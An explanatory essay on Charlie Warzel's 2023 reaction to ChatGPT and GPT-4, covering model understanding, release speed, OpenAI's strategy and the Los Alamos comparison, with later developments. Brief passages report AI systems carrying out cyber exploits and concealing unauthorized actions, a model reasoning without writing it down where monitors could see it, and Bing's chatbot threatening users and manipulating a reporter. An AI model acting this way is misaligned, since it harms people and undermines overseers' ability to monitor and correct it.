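# Charlie Warzel's early reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2023)

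## Who Charlie Warzel is and what he wrote in 2023

Charlie Warzel is an American technology journalist, a staff writer at The Atlantic and the author of its newsletter Galaxy Brain. In the first half of 2023 he wrote and spoke repeatedly about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to an instruction. He was responding first to ChatGPT, a chatbot that the company OpenAI had put online in late 2022, and then to GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023. His main essay from those months, "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?", came out within days of GPT-4. In it he argued that neither the public nor the people building the new models could say what the models were or what they would do.

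Warzel covered social media before he turned to AI. He was a producer at NBC News and a technology writer for the trade magazine Adweek before he became a senior technology writer at BuzzFeed News, according to Scribe Publications' *Charlie Warzel*. Penguin Random House's *Charlie Warzel* describes his BuzzFeed beat as the biggest technology platforms, disinformation and information warfare. In 2019 he moved to the Opinion section of The New York Times, whose editors promised a regular newsletter on where technology, media and politics meet, according to Talking Biz News' *BuzzFeed tech reporter Warzel to join NY Times opinion page*. He was also lead writer of the paper's Privacy Project and co-wrote "One Nation Tracked", a seven-part investigation of smartphone location data. The Atlantic hired him as a contributing writer in November 2021 and later as a staff writer, according to Editor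 & Publisher's *The Atlantic announces hire of Charlie Warzel as staff writer*. By then he had also co-written *Out of Office*, a book on working from home.

By 2023, Warzel had spent about a decade watching what happens after a company releases a product to millions of people, and he had no particular background in machine learning. This probably explains much of his approach to writing about AI. He tended to ask who was using a tool, and whether they knew it, before asking how it worked. Derek Thompson, a colleague at The Atlantic who interviewed him in March 2023, introduced him to listeners as "a bard of uncertainty when it comes to technology".

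Before ChatGPT existed, Warzel illustrated an issue of his newsletter with an AI-generated picture and faced a fierce backlash online. He then wrote about the episode and interviewed the cartoonist and editor Matt Bors. According to Six Colors' *AI art and the fate of the artist*, Bors was more alarmed by how fast the pictures were improving than by their quality, since they still had obvious flaws. Warzel's reporting had therefore included a complaint about speed before he made his own in 2023, although the earlier one was about illustrators' livelihoods.

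The Atlantic and OpenAI announced a partnership on 29 May 2024. It puts the magazine's articles into ChatGPT with attribution and a link, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024). It also lets OpenAI train its models on the magazine's archive, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). Everything Warzel published on AI in the first half of 2023 came out at least ten months before the deal.

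### ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4

People used these three names almost interchangeably in early 2023, which caused some confusion. GPT-4 is a large language model. ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot are products that people type into, and both run on models of that kind.

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is, roughly, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer feeds it a stretch of real writing, say "she poured the tea into the", and the network gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might follow. The real text continues with "cup". If the network gave "cup" a probability of 5 percent, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to raise that probability, then moves on to the next stretch, repeating the process an enormous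 number of times. The network picks up whatever grammar and facts about tea it has because they improve its predictions, without anyone typing them in.

The model produces text in the same way. The user writes a prompt, which is an instruction or question. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the end. The calculation then runs again on the longer text.

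The procedure I have just described has two consequences that matter for reading Warzel. An LLM is a black box in the sense that engineers can look at every number in it and still be unable to tell why it gave one answer rather than another. Also, no step in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

A guest on The New Republic's *The Great A.I. Hallucination* described ChatGPT as essentially working out which words tend to go together in human writing on the internet. He thought more than half of its answers to factual questions were true, and that this made it more misleading, because users came to assume it could tell true from false. Fluent but made-up answers are usually called hallucinations.

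ChatGPT first ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI had further trained the model on sample conversations and people's ratings of alternative answers, so that it would reply to users instead of just continuing their text. Its successor, GPT-4, scored in the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, Scientific American reported. GPT-4 did poorly on the Advanced Placement English exams, however, and it still hallucinated and gave biased answers. OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT to subscribers who paid $20 a month.

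Bing is Microsoft's search engine, and Microsoft is a major backer of OpenAI. Bing's chatbot combined an OpenAI model with web search, so it could look things up and write answers from what it found. In February Warzel described the new Bing as running on ChatGPT. He had corrected this by 21 March, explaining in his interview with Thompson (2023), in *The AI Revolution Could Be Bigger and Weirder Than We Can Imagine*, that the chatbot had turned out to contain GPT-4, or an early version of it. Some members of the public and the journalists covering the chatbot had therefore unknowingly been talking to GPT-4 for weeks before OpenAI announced it.

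In the interview, Warzel said that he and Thompson were among the "true sickos" who paid to experiment with the technology. Other people were using it through Bing, perhaps without knowing it, and office workers were about to encounter it in Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and Google Docs. He concluded that it was hard to know how many people were using the tool.

### The order of events

ChatGPT spread quickly. Warzel put it at more than 30 million users after two months. In January 2023 David Banks, the New York City schools chancellor, banned it, and by finals week in May a student of the writer Sue Halpern walked through a college library and found it open on just about every laptop, as Halpern (2023) recounts. Warzel's pieces fall into the same months:

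- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", in the words of Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025).
- **6 and 7 February 2023:** Google announced its search chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft presented the new Bing a day later.
- **8 February:** Warzel published *The Most Important Job Skill of This Century*, on the craft of writing prompts. The Atlantic also ran it under the headline "Talking to AI Might Be the Most Important Skill of This Century", the one quoted in Meanlaura's *Are librarians the next prompt engineers?*
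- **The same week:** He wrote "Is This the Week AI Changed Everything?", on the two search launches.
- **2 March:** He discussed that piece with his colleague Amanda Mull on the magazine's podcast, in The Atlantic's *What AI Means for Search* (2023). The episode's billing asked whether such products were "a new Skynet or just a new Clippy", that is, the murderous computer of the Terminator films or Microsoft's old cartoon paperclip.
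- **14 March:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
- **Later that week:** The Atlantic published "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?"
- **21 March:** Thompson's podcast, Plain English, carried the interview about GPT-4.
- **Spring to July:** Warzel went on writing and speaking about generative AI, including what it might do to people's jobs.

Warzel's article on prompts came out a day after Microsoft's event, and his March essay only days after GPT-4, so he probably had very little time with the model. But he had several months of other people's reactions to draw on. In February he had reported that people who had seen early tests of GPT-4 spoke of it like "something out of science fiction", and in the same article he admitted that he found it difficult to know how much of the hype to believe. The March essay came more from that difficulty than from anything GPT-4 had done by then.

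### "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?"

In the essay, Warzel reports on his own disorientation. He opens with GPT-4, which has left him both overwhelmed and tired. For some weeks he had been putting his questions to AI researchers, academics, entrepreneurs and people building products on the models, and the more of them he spoke to, the clearer it became that nobody had good answers to the large questions.

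Warzel settled on the phrase "radical uncertainty", which came from his interview with Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company Waymark makes AI video tools. Someone about to roll a die does not know which number will come up, but does know that there are six possibilities and how likely each one is. Under radical uncertainty, a person cannot even list the possibilities. Labenz was a useful source because he used the models in his daily work and expected a great deal from them.

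Warzel then turns to the people who make the models and to the black-box problem. He also brings in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that would match human thinking across most tasks. Building one is OpenAI's stated goal. Some of those who worry about AGI are called "doomers" because they expect catastrophe, while people who promote the technology's promise are called "boosters". Warzel is neither, and he is visibly worn out by both. He next discusses the experts' disagreement over whether a language model understands anything, including the view of critics who call it a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning.

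Warzel reports other people's forecasts but makes none of his own. He also doesn't propose a policy programme or ask anyone to do anything in particular. The historian Yuval Noah Harari did make a recommendation that same month, in an opinion piece published in The New York Times on 24 March with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. They argued that the race to dominate the market should not set the speed at which companies deploy AI (Fortune, 2023). Warzel shares much of their worry.

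The essay is hard to grade in hindsight because Warzel makes no predictions. But he does claim that, in March 2023, AI's builders did not know what they had built, and evidence can count for or against that. He closes with a comparison to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where physicists designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

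## What he was uncertain about: the abilities of the models

Warzel's March 2023 essay mixes three questions: what GPT-4 could do at the time, whether a language model understands anything, and what later models would be able to do. Anyone with a subscription could learn a good deal about GPT-4's abilities by testing it. People could still disagree after years of testing about whether it understood anything, because they disagree about what "understanding" means. Later models couldn't be tested because they didn't exist yet.

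Nathan Labenz's phrase "radical uncertainty" best fits the question about later models. In 2023 nobody could have listed what GPT-4's successors might be able to do, let alone given odds. The phrase fits GPT-4 itself less well, because people could measure its abilities, even though they hadn't yet measured most of them. Warzel applies the phrase to everything, which makes the situation in 2023 look more uncertain than his evidence supports.

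### What GPT-4 could do

An employee of a large technology company that builds language models told Warzel that people in the field still knew little about how the models work, and that this was what frightened the pessimists among them. Warzel withheld the employee's name because the company didn't let its staff discuss its products. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but companies have since conceded the point in public. At the end of 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still stated on its research page that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

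However, people can know what a thing does without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain why it relieved pain. But a language model can be given endless different prompts, and a task that fails with one wording may succeed with another. This makes it very hard to show that GPT-4 can't do something, even though one good answer is enough to show that it can.

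Warzel's own examples from that month have a related weakness. When Thompson asked him for a clever use of GPT-4, he described someone on Twitter who had asked the model to imagine it was in charge of $100 and to build a legal business. It chose environmentally friendly products, and the person then worked with it on the website and logo. Warzel also liked that Bing's chatbot could work out whether an IKEA bed would fit in a Ford Fiesta. The technology, he said, "just makes lots of inferences, right or wrong". But people post their most striking results, so a collection of them is very weak evidence of how often the inferences are right.

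OpenAI offered more systematic evidence in the form of exam results. GPT-4's score on the simulated bar exam seems to place it above most aspiring lawyers. Warzel got his reason for doubting this from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who had recently written about such tests with her colleague David Krakauer.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test of an older language model, BERT. Researchers gave it short arguments and asked it to pick which of two statements was consistent with each. One argument held that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT did nearly as well as people. A research group then found that certain words in the statements,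 such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group rewrote the questions to remove those clues, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing. Researchers call relying on such clues shortcut learning.

A bar exam works for humans because someone who can answer the questions can usually also follow a client's story and notice what is missing from it, so the examiners don't have to test for that. A language model that can answer the questions may not have those other abilities. GPT-4's poor results in Advanced Placement English, an exam for high-school students, suggest that its mix of abilities was different from a human's, since few people who beat nine in ten bar candidates would struggle there.

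This doesn't show that GPT-4 passed the bar exam by a shortcut. The researchers found BERT's shortcut only by altering the test, and somebody would have to alter the law questions to check whether GPT-4 used one too. Mitchell and Krakauer also acknowledge that if a model's correlations keep producing right answers however people change the questions, "shortcut" may no longer be the right word for them.

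### Whether a language model understands anything

Mitchell told Warzel that experts disagreed about the models' abilities. At one end, prominent researchers saw the beginnings of understanding in the models, and at the other, experts called them "stochastic parrots", a term from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

The critics argue that a model trained on text learns the form of language without its meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. A model can use the word correctly but has never felt the sensation, and on this view, understanding the word means connecting it to the sensation, not to other words. Their opponents reply that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. If so, a model that has learned how tickling relates to skin, laughter and squirming has learned much of what the word means, and it may be able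 to learn this from text alone.

Warzel illustrated the split with a survey he found in Mitchell's paper. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed.

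Warzel and Mitchell both attribute this result to 480 researchers. Although 480 people completed the survey, the percentages come from the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5 percent of the researchers who met that criterion. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 61 percent of respondents in the United States agreed with the statement, compared with 31 percent in Europe. A different mix of countries might well have produced a clear majority one way or the other.

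I think the wording matters more than the sample for anyone applying the result to GPT-4. The statement was about what some model could do in principle, so a researcher who thought no existing model understood anything could still agree with it. It also covered only models trained on text, while GPT-4 could take images as input. When Michael and colleagues asked about models with access to images or other kinds of data, 67 percent agreed, though that still left the field divided.

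Such a split does not mean that no one can know. Part of the disagreement may have been about words. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use it as they thought the field should, so two researchers who agreed on every fact about the models could have given opposite answers. Where the disagreement was about facts, one side was right, and some of the people on that side may have had good reasons.

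Respondents who thought that a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to think that recent work was moving towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42), and less likely to think that the field put too much effort into making models bigger (−0.35). These moderate correlations suggest that some people were expressing a general optimism or pessimism about language models as well as a judgement on this question.

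A better argument for "no one can know" is that the available tests can't settle the matter, as Mitchell and Krakauer believe. Many of the survey's respondents seem to have agreed, since only 36 percent thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. But as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes, Mitchell and Krakauer offer neither a definition of understanding nor a way to evaluate it. Until someone does, the claim that no one can know will remain unclear.

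Warzel and most of his readers were not experts, and an even split among specialists is a good reason for an outsider to suspend judgement. But it isn't evidence that the specialists had no basis for their views.

### Newport's argument from the mechanism

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thought people already knew enough to rule out the larger fears. He was answering Harari, Harris and Raskin's opinion piece rather than Warzel, but his argument applies to both. In *What Kind of Mind does ChatGPT have?*, a New Yorker essay published about four weeks after Warzel's, Newport (2023) invites readers to imagine inventing ChatGPT themselves.

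Newport starts with a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1948. Shannon wrote down "the", opened a book at random, read until he came to "the" and copied the word after it. Then he looked for that word elsewhere, and so on. The result was nearly English. Newport improves the game by matching several words at a time and counting each similar passage in a huge library as a vote for the next word. He then adds rules that change the weight of the votes. If someone asks for a scene from *Seinfeld*, for example, words from sitcom scripts count for more. No team could write enough rules by hand, so the program has to learn its own through the usual training to predict the next word.

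Newport concludes that ChatGPT imitates and recombines what people have written. His main example is a request for instructions, in the style of the King James Bible, for removing a peanut-butter sandwich from a VCR. The prose was excellent, but it advised prying the sandwich loose with a knife, which wouldn't work well in a narrow slot. He infers that ChatGPT has no internal model of a stuck sandwich. He adds that the network never changes once training ends and keeps no memory of past conversations. He writes that such programs are "incapable of hatching diabolical plans" and that if a superintelligent machine ever arrives, it won't be a large language model.

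Newport's description of the training is sound, and it rules out a chatbot that secretly rewrites itself while talking to its users. But it covers only how the network was made and leaves open what the finished network computes. Newport calls those calculations "inscrutable" and says only that they amount to something more or less like his voting scheme. So the claim about the sandwich really comes from one bad answer, given by a model older than GPT-4, and not from the mechanism.

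The point about memory has a different problem, because even if the network is fixed, programmers can build software around it that saves notes and feeds them back in. A reader raised this in a comment on *My Thoughts on ChatGPT*, Newport's short summary of his essay. In that summary, Newport blames part of the alarm on people not understanding how chatbots work.

Later events have undercut Newport's reassurance about diabolical plans. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of research at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Whether that counts as planning in the human sense is debatable, but a reader of Newport's essay would not have expected such behaviour.

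In 2023 Newport wrote that ChatGPT had "no actual conception of what it's talking about", but in a later post, *When it Comes to AI*, he accepts that these fixed networks can "encode an impressive amount of understanding and knowledge". He still denies that they want anything, plan anything or are conscious.

### The black box in 2026

Newport advised looking inside the black box. Interpretability researchers do this by trying to work out from a network's internal numbers what the network is doing and why.

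Researchers can now see more of what happens inside a model than anyone could in 2023. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in one layer's numbers would affect the model's output, then averages these effects over many positions in a text to get a fixed formula for translating the layer's numbers into words. Researchers can use it to identify concepts that the model is using partway through a problem, some of which may never appear in its answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as an early result a version that sorts the model's internal states into groups, fits a separate formula to each and learns to ignore the groups that give poor readings. These intermediate concepts make it hard to see the model as merely pasting together old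 sentences, although a list of words falls far short of explaining how the model works.

The leading interpretability teams no longer put a full explanation of models first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues (2025), explained that Google DeepMind's team had given up its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models in favour of more practical problems. A year later Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic. His team had mainly aimed to break a network into components that people can interpret and show how these produce its behaviour. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text already help to monitor Anthropic's models in use, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

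Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the easier ways to see what a model is doing. This method has become less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. So the anonymous employee's 2023 remark is still true of the mechanism as a whole, even if engineers can now sometimes find out what a model was considering when it acted.

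### From "radical uncertainty" to "good enough"

By August 2025 Warzel had become less uncertain and more disillusioned. *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* (Warzel, 2025) begins with a video in which the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta interviews an AI recreation of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Warzel felt he was losing his mind as he watched, a feeling he thought had become typical of the period.

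He then asks whether generative AI might be "just good enough", useful to many people without being revolutionary, rather than a god or a fraud. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised Ph.D.-level expertise, but early users found hallucinations and mistakes in simple arithmetic. Warzel writes that the models "don't think" and only predict and arrange pieces of language. In 2023 he had reported this view through Mitchell as one of two positions, and now he held it himself. He gives no new argument for it, and it has the same gap as Newport's, since describing the output procedure doesn't settle what goes on inside the models.

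He also sees little compelling evidence that the models will advance without "some kind of quantum research leap". He raises the possibility of a plateau as a question, but calls it the only scenario that "doesn't sound all that insane", which suggests it is his best guess. He worries that society might reorganise itself around a technology that never delivers on its grandest promises.

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *“AI” skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), a newsletter from the podcast that Bender co-hosts, took Warzel's headline as a sign that opinion was turning against AI. His essay is less dismissive than that reading suggests. He accepts that the tools are helpful for coding and says their adoption has already changed the economy and the internet.

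The guess about a plateau proved wrong within the next fifteen months. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both use the products formed by picking one number from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiplying them together. The permanent adds up all the possible products, while the determinant subtracts half of them, which makes fast methods possible. The proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks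 every logical step.

Exam scores also rose steeply. When Phan and colleagues (January 2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the comparison isn't exact, but tools alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Perhaps the companies did make the research leap that Warzel thought necessary. If so, his sentence was literally correct, though he plainly didn't expect the leap so soon.

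His doubts hold up better when models are tested on ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, has been testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models averaged 65 percent in October. They say benchmark scores are higher partly because test-makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and companies sometimes train a model for a particular test. This is close to Mitchell's objection to the bar exam.

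*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging about 82 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. Warzel asked in 2025 whether the models would ever develop real creative ingenuity. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are strong evidence that they can produce original work, but Epoch's results suggest that they don't do so dependably across a working week.

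Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the same model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He also thinks it is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends it mainly for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who mostly wants help with emails and recipes may therefore still think "good enough" describes what they get, even though Warzel was wrong about where the models were heading.

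## His unease at the speed of release

Warzel's worry about speed goes back to "Is This the Week AI Changed Everything?", his February 2023 article on the search launches at Google and Microsoft. Google had 93 percent of search traffic, and rumours about Microsoft's plans had pushed it into a "code-red" effort in January, according to *Google and Microsoft both announce AI powered search*. Google announced Bard first, but an astronomer quickly spotted a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in the chatbot's sample output, and the company lost roughly 8 percent of its market value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "The race starts today" when he presented the new Bing. He promised to move fast and have a lot of fun, according to Domus' *AI is forever changing how we search the Internet* (2023).

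Warzel saw two companies trying to outdo each other with a product that many people rely on. An ordinary search engine returns a list of pages for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot writes a single answer, so the company has handed the comparing to a model. Warzel wanted to know who decides what to entrust to such models when even their makers can't explain them. The billing for his March podcast on search offered two possibilities, Skynet and Clippy, but left out the more ordinary problem of people trusting a fairly useful tool too much.

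He also asked who would pay for the computing. Generating an answer word by word costs far more than looking up a list of links. One estimate from that month put the cost of adding ChatGPT's output to Google's searches at about $36 billion a year.

The new Bing went wrong almost at once. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, pointed out errors in Microsoft's own demonstration and collected threats the chatbot had made to users in *Bing* (Willison, 2023). His later timeline, *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024), runs from the launch on 7 February to 17 February, the day after the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot urged him to leave his wife. It also includes a forum post from 23 November 2022, in which a user in India, where Microsoft had been quietly testing a preview, complained that a chatbot called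 "Sidney" was misbehaving. At least one warning was therefore public eleven weeks before the launch, though nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the people who set the date had seen it.

Once Willison got access, he began to understand why Microsoft had taken the risk. "It's really good," he wrote, because he found a chatbot that could run searches and combine the results far more interesting than ChatGPT. Anyone arguing for holding such a product back has to consider the benefits its users would have missed.

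### The argument in the March essay

By the time GPT-4 came out, Warzel's unease had become something close to an argument. He spreads it over several passages of "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?", but it comes to roughly this:

- The companies that build the models can't explain how they work.
- Competition leads them to release the models anyway, and they tell the public too little about them.
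- A small group of people once made social media enormous very quickly, and much of the harm that followed was reasonably predictable.
- Nobody, Sam Altman included, has shown why the public should trust him with decisions of this size.

There is good evidence for the claim about competition. According to the Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some OpenAI employees were nervous that the company was rushing out an unfinished ChatGPT, but Altman went ahead, partly to beat a competitor to market. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The safety reason deserves some weight, since full details would help careless developers as well as careful ones. But competition, unlike safety, explains why outsiders could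 not inspect the model confidentially.

Warzel knew the history of social media better than any other part of his argument, and he is most persuasive when he uses it to explain companies' motives. A company that earns money from growth will tend to find out about harm after it has grown. However, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the "radical uncertainty" he describes elsewhere in the essay. If nobody can list what the new models might do, their harms can't also be reasonably predictable. He could resolve this by separating the foreseeable harms from the rest. Anyone could have predicted in March 2023 that students would cheat with chatbots and that people would believe made-up answers, and the history of social media supports preparing for problems of that kind. It offers much less guidance on harms that nobody had thought of.

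In *Reading the GPT Leaves*, Beutler asked his podcast listeners to imagine going back to just before Friendster and choosing whether to stop social media, do nothing, or warn people that a pleasant novelty would soon consume much of their lives. Warzel's essay is a warning of this sort.

His doubt about trust looked stronger eight months later. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within days. Warzel and the journalist Karen Hao interviewed ten current and former employees for "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI". Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that ChatGPT had driven two groups at the company further apart. Those who wanted to sell products saw how much demand there was, while those who feared AI saw 100 million people using a tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and concluded that they had been right to want to slow down. Willison (2023) thought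 the report strongly supported the theory that this disagreement had caused the firing. Hao was more careful and said that nobody outside the board knew why it had acted. She concluded that, whatever the motive, a handful of people had fought over the direction of the technology while almost everyone else had no say in it.

If Warzel's four claims are true, a company that can't explain its product and has a commercial reason to hurry shouldn't be the only judge of whether the product is ready. That supports disclosure and outside testing, whatever the release date. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4 to itself. For that, Warzel would need to show that waiting would have led to a better decision, either because the builders would have learned something important in the meantime or because someone more trustworthy would have taken over, and he doesn't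 argue for either.

Others went further within days. Harari and Harris signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, demanding that laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

### The case for releasing early

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, supported going ahead. "Hell yeah," he told Warzel, arguing that people should get involved early, while they could still shape the tools. The history of social media supports his argument. By the time most critics took it on, billions of people had formed habits around it and industries depended on its advertising, so even small changes were hard to make. If more people had argued over its design in the first year or two, they might have changed it.

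Schmidt recognized the dangers. That spring he and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published an essay in The Atlantic titled *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*. He and Warzel therefore agreed about much of the history, but disagreed about whether taking part gives people any control. A user who reports a bad answer may help improve the next version, but the company decides whether there will be one, and when.

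Altman had made the fullest case for early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), posted on 24 February, three weeks before GPT-4. He argues that a gradual transition to powerful AI is better than a sudden one. If companies release each system as they build it, people can find out what it does and governments can write rules while the stakes are still low. If a laboratory instead worked in secret until it had something extraordinary, everyone else would have no time to adjust. Developers also learn from real use, which Altman considers essential because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.

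Altman adds a more technical argument, which separates how soon AGI arrives from how fast AI improves after that, which people in the field call takeoff. He thinks the safest combination is an early arrival with a slow takeoff. Part of his reason is what he calls a compute overhang. Suppose AI research stalls for ten years while factories keep making faster chips. When the breakthrough comes, its owners could immediately run it on an enormous stock of hardware, and its abilities might improve suddenly. If the same breakthrough came early, the shortage of chips would limit it. Altman also believes an early arrival would make it easier for developers to coordinate.

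The weak point in Altman's argument is coordination between developers. On the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, one reader of *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* granted that an early arrival could help developers to cooperate, but only if they were really trying to. The reader thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made cooperation harder, and found Altman's reasoning suspicious because of the profit motive. Altman writes in the post that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the harms came to outweigh the benefits, and he lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms. Nadella, whose product used OpenAI's model, had announced a race seventeen days before the post.

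Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares Altman's post to a statement from an oil company that does not regret its past drilling, does not plan to stop, and promises to behave very well once climate change becomes a crisis. The comparison is a little unfair, because Altman names some commitments. He says companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that it may be important at some point to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows. He also points to OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit could override commercial interests and investors' returns were capped. But when the nonprofit's board used its power in November 2023, its decision was reversed in less than a week, and OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

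Gradual release also needs enough time between steps. Ten weeks separated ChatGPT from the new Bing, and GPT-4 followed five weeks after that. David Banks banned ChatGPT from New York City's schools in January and changed his mind in May. This is the kind of learning Altman hoped for, but it took about four months, and OpenAI replaced its best model during that time.

OpenAI could fairly say that it had not rushed GPT-4. By its own account, it spent six months making the model safer and brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. It reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. This was more preparation than most software gets, and Warzel's essay might leave a reader thinking there had been hardly any. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself, and people had already been using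 an early version of the model in Bing.

### Los Alamos and the fear of extinction

Warzel ends the March essay by comparing the state of mind at AI companies to that at the wartime laboratory in Los Alamos. He says he doesn't expect current language models to kill everyone, and that he lacks the technical knowledge to judge what later ones might do. But people at AI companies talked of building something momentous and possibly catastrophic, and he wonders whether the physicists felt the same and asked themselves whether someone else would build the bomb if they didn't. His last line is that the physicists at least knew what they were building.

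Many Manhattan Project physicists joined because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious project, Joseph Rotblat resigned, but hardly anyone followed him. The first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. Competition can start a project and then stop mattering to the people who continue it. That is a better reason to worry about Nadella's race than the comparison to explosions.

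The physicists did have one serious doubt. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, heating the surrounding air until the reaction spread across the planet. Hans Bethe soon judged this to be practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), after the United States had already exploded several bombs. For the fire to spread, the heated air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the danger, they found that the losses were larger at every temperature. They still called for more work, citing the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" for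 parts of the argument.

Warzel's line is too generous, but the difference he found is real. The physicists could assess their worst fear by calculating which of two rates was larger. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a language model. GPT-4's builders can't compute from its billions of parameters how likely it is to help someone commit a crime, so they have to rely on testing.

Two betting pools illustrate the difference. Before the first atomic test, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion, with guesses ranging from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The result was above 20,000 tons, well within that range. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting on OpenAI's troubles quoted by Willison (2023), and the real number passed a million within five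 days. The employees were betting on the model's popularity, not its abilities, but the result was still outside the range of their guesses.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood it well enough to make it work, but that didn't settle what they ought to do, and a few politicians and generals decided how to use it. Even if OpenAI could explain every number in GPT-4, Warzel could still just as reasonably ask why anyone should trust Altman.

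The nuclear comparison soon became common, and it attracted critics. Harris and Raskin opened a presentation with it that spring, and The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) accused them of using it to frighten people, since nuclear technology also produces carbon-free energy. It also warned that excessive caution has victims too, citing the obstruction of nuclear power. Stanford FSI's *Today’s AI Threat* objects that the analogy encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Warzel largely avoids this objection because he compares the builders of the two technologies, not the damage they could do, although a reader who remembers only the words "Los Alamos" may miss the distinction.

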